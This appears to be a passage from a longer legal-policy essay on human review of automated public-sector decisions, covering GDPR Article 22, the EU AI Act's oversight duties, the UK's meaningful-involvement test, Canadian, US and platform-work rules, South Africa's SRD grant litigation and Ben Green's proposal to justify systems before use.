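Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the loss of a benefit. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will normally need to rely on the last exception. Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an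 agency might try to avoid it by having an official sign each decision.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

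The ruling did not specify how strong the influence has to be. A high rate of agreement between officials and the system is the obvious evidence, but, as with VioGén in Spain, it may only mean that the system is accurate. A court would learn more by also asking what officials do when the system's output is wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment as applying to the whole process, so a decision can count as automated even when the official has real power to change it. They conclude that an agency could meet every human oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

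### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act of 2024 regulates systems it classes as high-risk, including many governments use for benefits, migration and policing. Article 14 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and stop the system.

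Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article places a duty on the reviewer personally.

Polish job centre managers who prohibited clerks from changing a jobseeker's profile would have denied them the authority that Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires. The article also requires that reviewers have the necessary support, but the Act does not define that support, so it is less clear whether a caseload of 180 files a day would break the rule.

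Agencies do not have to comply with these articles yet. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists migration and access to essential services among the fields affected.

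Laux and Ruschemeier find a mismatch between who causes automation bias and who has to deal with it. On automation bias, Article 14 requires only that the provider help reviewers stay aware of it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the agency controls the workload, the training and the atmosphere in the office. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that Article 26(2) should oblige the agency to raise awareness too, at least about the causes it controls. This reading is plausible, but Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias.

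The Act also lets a provider conclude that a system in one of the listed fields is not high-risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment. No authority checks that conclusion before the system goes on the market. Laux and Ruschemeier object that officials may rely too heavily on a system that its provider intended only as support. Providers have less room to use this exemption for risk scores, because the Act rules it out for systems that profile people.

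Another gap is fixed-rule software, because the AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. This exclusion probably covers Robodebt's income averaging. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so a similar system in Europe might fall outside the AI Act and still have to comply with the GDPR.

### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

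Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on such decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as the health records on which disability benefits depend. Under Article 22C, a person who faces a significant automated decision can get information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

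In March 2026 the data protection regulator, then called the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new test. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also consider the relevant data and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. The agency has to meet these conditions for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. It should also record what the reviewer did.

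Under the draft, entering data does not count as involvement in the decision, so the Arkansas nurses would not have counted as meaningfully involved once the formula took over. The Polish clerks whose managers had prohibited changes would not have counted either, even though the software allowed changes.

The test fits the DWP's advances model less well. The employee who checks a flagged request does not know that a model picked it, so she can hardly be expected to understand its logic. But not knowing the score makes her judgement more independent. The ICO calls its criteria non-exhaustive, so they should allow for such a design.

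The draft also excludes software that applies a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. But it treats an assessment of benefit entitlement based on profiling as a decision. An ordinary income test falls between these examples, and the draft does not make clear how much evaluation such a test must involve before the safeguards apply. The final version should settle this, because errors in fixed rules caused much of the harm in Arkansas and Australia.

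The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance on automated decision-making and profiling closed on 29 May 2026 (Freeths, *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*). The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September. On 13 November the Commission still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), so agencies were working from the draft.

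### An incentive to add a signature

The safeguards in Article 22C do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. An agency can therefore reduce its duties to a claimant under this article by having an official look at the file, but this review helps the claimant only if the official is likely to notice a mistake.

In the earlier workload example, reviewers caught 20 percent of errors with a two-minute look and 80 percent with a full check. Suppose one agency gives every file the quick look, while another lets the software decide but fully checks any result that someone contests. The second agency corrects as many errors as the first only if at least one in four people affected by an error contests it, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If only one in ten contests, the second agency corrects 8 percent of errors.

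Neither arrangement is good, and a claimant would do best with both a proper review and a right to contest. A two-minute look may fail the legal test, and then the first agency owes the safeguards too. But a claimant can't easily show this without knowing how long the reviewer spent on the file. Other laws may still provide an appeal, as they do when the DWP refuses someone an advance.

### The duty to find out

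A British official who makes the final decision must also follow the general law on public decisions. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that this law requires a public authority to inquire into an AI system whose recommendations materially influence its decisions.

The argument is based on a 1970s dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. The education secretary doubted there was time, partly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out the original plan.

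The case reached the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, where Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers, so he lacked a proper basis for calling its decision unreasonable.

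Huq would apply the second question to software. An agency that relies heavily on a system's recommendations to refuse benefits should check the claimant's file and also find out how reliable the system is and whether it suits that purpose. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how far officials rely on the output. An agency that had never checked how its software treats back pay would be in a weak position if many of its refusals depended on one month's income.

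Claimants would still find it hard to win. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, the court said that authorities mainly decide for themselves what inquiries to make, and that judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability is central to a rational decision.

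This argument concerns how courts should apply the duty, and it goes beyond a requirement that officials read the file. *Bridges* (2020), a ruling on a different duty, lends it some support. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Officers checked each match before acting on it, but the court did not accept that this was enough to satisfy the equality duty.

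If courts accept Huq's argument, most of the work will fall to the agency. A caseworker with 30 files a day can't test software, but her managers can tell her that it often misreads back pay. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the source and quality of key data.

### Rules in Canada and the United States, and for platform workers

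Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers federal systems that assist or replace officials. A department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and it publishes the results, as the immigration department did for its visa software. The software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

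This puts officials where mistakes do the most harm, but that alone does not show that they prevent those mistakes. Most of the bail judges made decisions worse even though each had the final say.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued guidance requiring federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not an official oversees it. The guidance does not govern the county agencies and state courts that run many of the American systems studied so far.

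The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 provides the clearest power to overrule a system. It covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive requires these companies to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions and to give those people the authority to override the decisions. A person must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive also protects the overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing this job.

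That last protection deals with an obstacle that most of the other rules mention only indirectly, if at all. A government could extend it to its own reviewers without new technology.

| Law or guidance | Does it cover advice to an official? | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the decision draws strongly on it | Intervene where the safeguards apply | Find a lawful exception and provide safeguards |
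| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Yes, for high-risk systems | Understand, disregard, reverse and stop | Assign competent people and support them |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | No, if human involvement is meaningful | Influence the decision before it takes effect | Provide safeguards if involvement is not meaningful |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Make the final decision at higher impact levels | Assess the impact and publish the result |
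| US guidance of 2025 | Yes, if it is a principal basis for the decision | Oversee and intervene | Test, monitor, train staff and offer appeals |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Override automated decisions | Employ enough overseers and protect them |

### A South African grant that software refused

Courts can also strike down the rules governing an automated system. South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no other support, and it now pays 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that regulations in 2022 required people to apply through an online form. Software then checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and the regulations often treated the result as final.

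The bank check could count any deposit as income, so someone who borrowed money for a month or received a payment on behalf of a relative might seem too well off to qualify. Applicants could appeal only online. Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. That fall does not measure the software's mistakes, because the rules also determined how poor someone had to be.

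The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of them unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to allow in-person applications, increase the grant progressively and raise the income limit in line with the cost of living.

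*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the challengers told the appeal court that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 percent of the time and that the appeals process rejected 99 percent of appeals. If a third of the people who appealed had been wrongly excluded, 33 in every 100 appeals should have succeeded. Only one did, so appeals would have corrected at most about 3 percent of those errors. These figures come from one side of the case, and people who appeal may differ from those who do not. Still, they suggest that a right of appeal can leave most errors uncorrected.

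The government's main worry is cost. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the National Treasury said that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment and had still not ruled on 25 November, when officials told parliament that they could not finalise a permanent income support policy without the decision (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

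The High Court's orders addressed the rules and the application process. Having an official review the software's decisions would have achieved much less if the regulations had still required that official to treat a relative's money as income.

### Too much discretion and too little

Under administrative law, officials also exceed their discretion if they decide on grounds that the law does not allow. The Dutch clerks who gave girls smaller grants because the girls could sew would have trouble defending that today. An override made out of compassion can also be unlawful if the reviewer pays someone whom the statute plainly excludes.

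A public body wrongly fetters its discretion when it lets a blanket policy settle every case. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the House of Lords allowed a ministry to follow a policy for large numbers of applications as long as it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An official who has a statutory discretion but always follows an automated system's score does not meet this condition, and neither does an agency that tells its officials never to depart from the score.

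Strict caps on overrides create a legal problem. Suppose a reviewer has used her 40 overrides for the month and then finds another wrong refusal. If the statute entitles the claimant to the money, the cap does not justify withholding it. If the statute leaves the decision to the official's judgement, refusing only because the month's quota has run out looks like an unlawful fetter on that judgement. An agency can reduce the risk by having a colleague review any overrides beyond the cap, so that someone can always correct a wrong refusal.

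The law is less settled on how much thinking the official has to do. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) asks whether thinking is a duty that a decision-maker cannot delegate. It also notes the contrary view of the law professor Adam Samaha, who finds some justifications for rubber-stamping, such as reaching decent decisions at a tolerable cost when officials have too much work. Language models make the question more pressing because they can write plausible reasons for a decision that no official has thought about.

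A legal requirement of human thought can harm the person affected and benefit the agency that failed to meet it. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in full settlement of a tax debt, including interest. The taxpayer paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. On appeal, a majority of the Federal Court judges held that the letter was not a binding decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one.

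### Whether anyone can enforce awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier ask how a regulator could prove a breach of Article 14's requirement on awareness of automation bias. Because awareness is a state of mind, a provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider should have to check whether its measures work.

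Bias would still be difficult to prove. A single approval of a wrong output is weak evidence of it, since even the fairly good Reviewer A in the earlier example missed 40 percent of errors. An investigator needs many decisions, and rerunning an office's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert evidence is the most practical route for now. For example, an expert could examine what reviewers learned about the bias or use time stamps to see whether they were paying attention.

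The investigator also has to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the provider's own minimum of 80 percent. Missing that minimum does not necessarily make the result unlawful discrimination, and with only ten candidates of each sex, the difference is one person. A reviewer who accepts the list may have been careless or made a defensible judgement.

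Another difficulty Laux and Ruschemeier point to is that automation bias is the only bias the Act names. A provider could respond by designing screens that encourage people to reject outputs. That might protect the provider from a complaint about over-reliance while making decisions worse, as overrides appear to have done in federal probation. They suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI more generally.

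A standard that required agencies to measure results would be easier to enforce than one about reviewers' awareness, because an inspector can check a team's results on planted cases without knowing what anyone was thinking. It would be less useful for decisions about fairness, or about the care a disabled person needs, where experienced officials may disagree on the right answer.

### Green's case for justifying the system first

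Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws in the policies themselves, not just in their enforcement. The available evidence suggested that people could not do what the policies expected of them. The policies also gave governments a way to defend faulty or contested systems, since an agency could answer criticism by pointing to the official who made the final decision.

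Green proposes a two-stage process that would shift the burden of justification to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and decide whether to approve it.

Michigan's unemployment agency would have struggled to pass the first stage. If the agency had tested its fraud software on 100 closed claims, it would probably have found the fault, because 85 percent of the findings the software made on its own were wrong. It could also have given the same claims to its officials to see whether they noticed that the earnings were averages.

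Tests with closed files and planted errors partly answer the objection that an agency cannot prove that oversight works until it has used the system, and a limited trial can provide the remaining evidence. In the Colorado study, for example, the county learned whether the score helped before relying on it for every family. But a small agency may lack the cases or the statisticians for a trial. It could use results from elsewhere, though differences in caseload and training would make them less reliable.

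Public approval also does not guarantee a fair system. The Dutch parliament, for example, passed the legislation behind the childcare benefits scandal. Elected politicians may be glad to approve a system that is supposed to catch cheats. A rule requiring agencies to publish test results would give opponents concrete evidence, but it could not make anyone act on it.

Green's proposal can also favour the existing way of making decisions, which nobody has had to justify. If officials working alone treat people arbitrarily, delaying a better system also does harm. The fairest test is to compare the proposed combination of software and reviewers with what the office does now, using the same cases.

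Canada's impact assessments and the American requirement to test systems before use are already steps toward Green's proposal. But an agency could comply with either and still not know what share of wrong outputs its reviewers would catch, which is the most important evidence for Green's first stage.

### Why individual review should stay

Evidence about a system as a whole does not decide a particular person's case. An agency might reasonably adopt a system that is wrong 2 percent of the time, but 20 people in every 1,000 would still receive a wrong decision. Each of them needs someone who can hear what happened and change the result. This is the practical side of what Binns calls individual justice, which the rule against fettering protects wherever a statute calls for judgement.

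Reviewers can also reveal faults that appear after testing. Staff in Allegheny County departed from scores that a technical problem had corrupted. Approving the system years earlier would not have prevented that fault. A law that eliminated human reviewers because oversight often fails would also have eliminated this protection.

Going to court is a slow substitute for review by an official. An official with the claimant's bank statement and the authority to act on it could identify a mistaken deposit in an afternoon, whereas the South African challengers began their case in July 2023 and were still waiting for the appeal ruling more than three years later. Judicial review also has difficulties with automated decisions. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, gave a lecture on where its methods suit such decisions and where they do not yet.

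None of this answers Green's complaint that agencies use reviewers as cover. The better response is to stop accepting a reviewer's presence as evidence that a system is safe. A legislature could require the agency to test the system and its reviewers together before launch and after major changes, and to give every claimant access to an official who can overturn the result. It could also make these duties independent, so that an agency could not avoid testing by hiring more reviewers or deny claimants access to an official because its software had passed.
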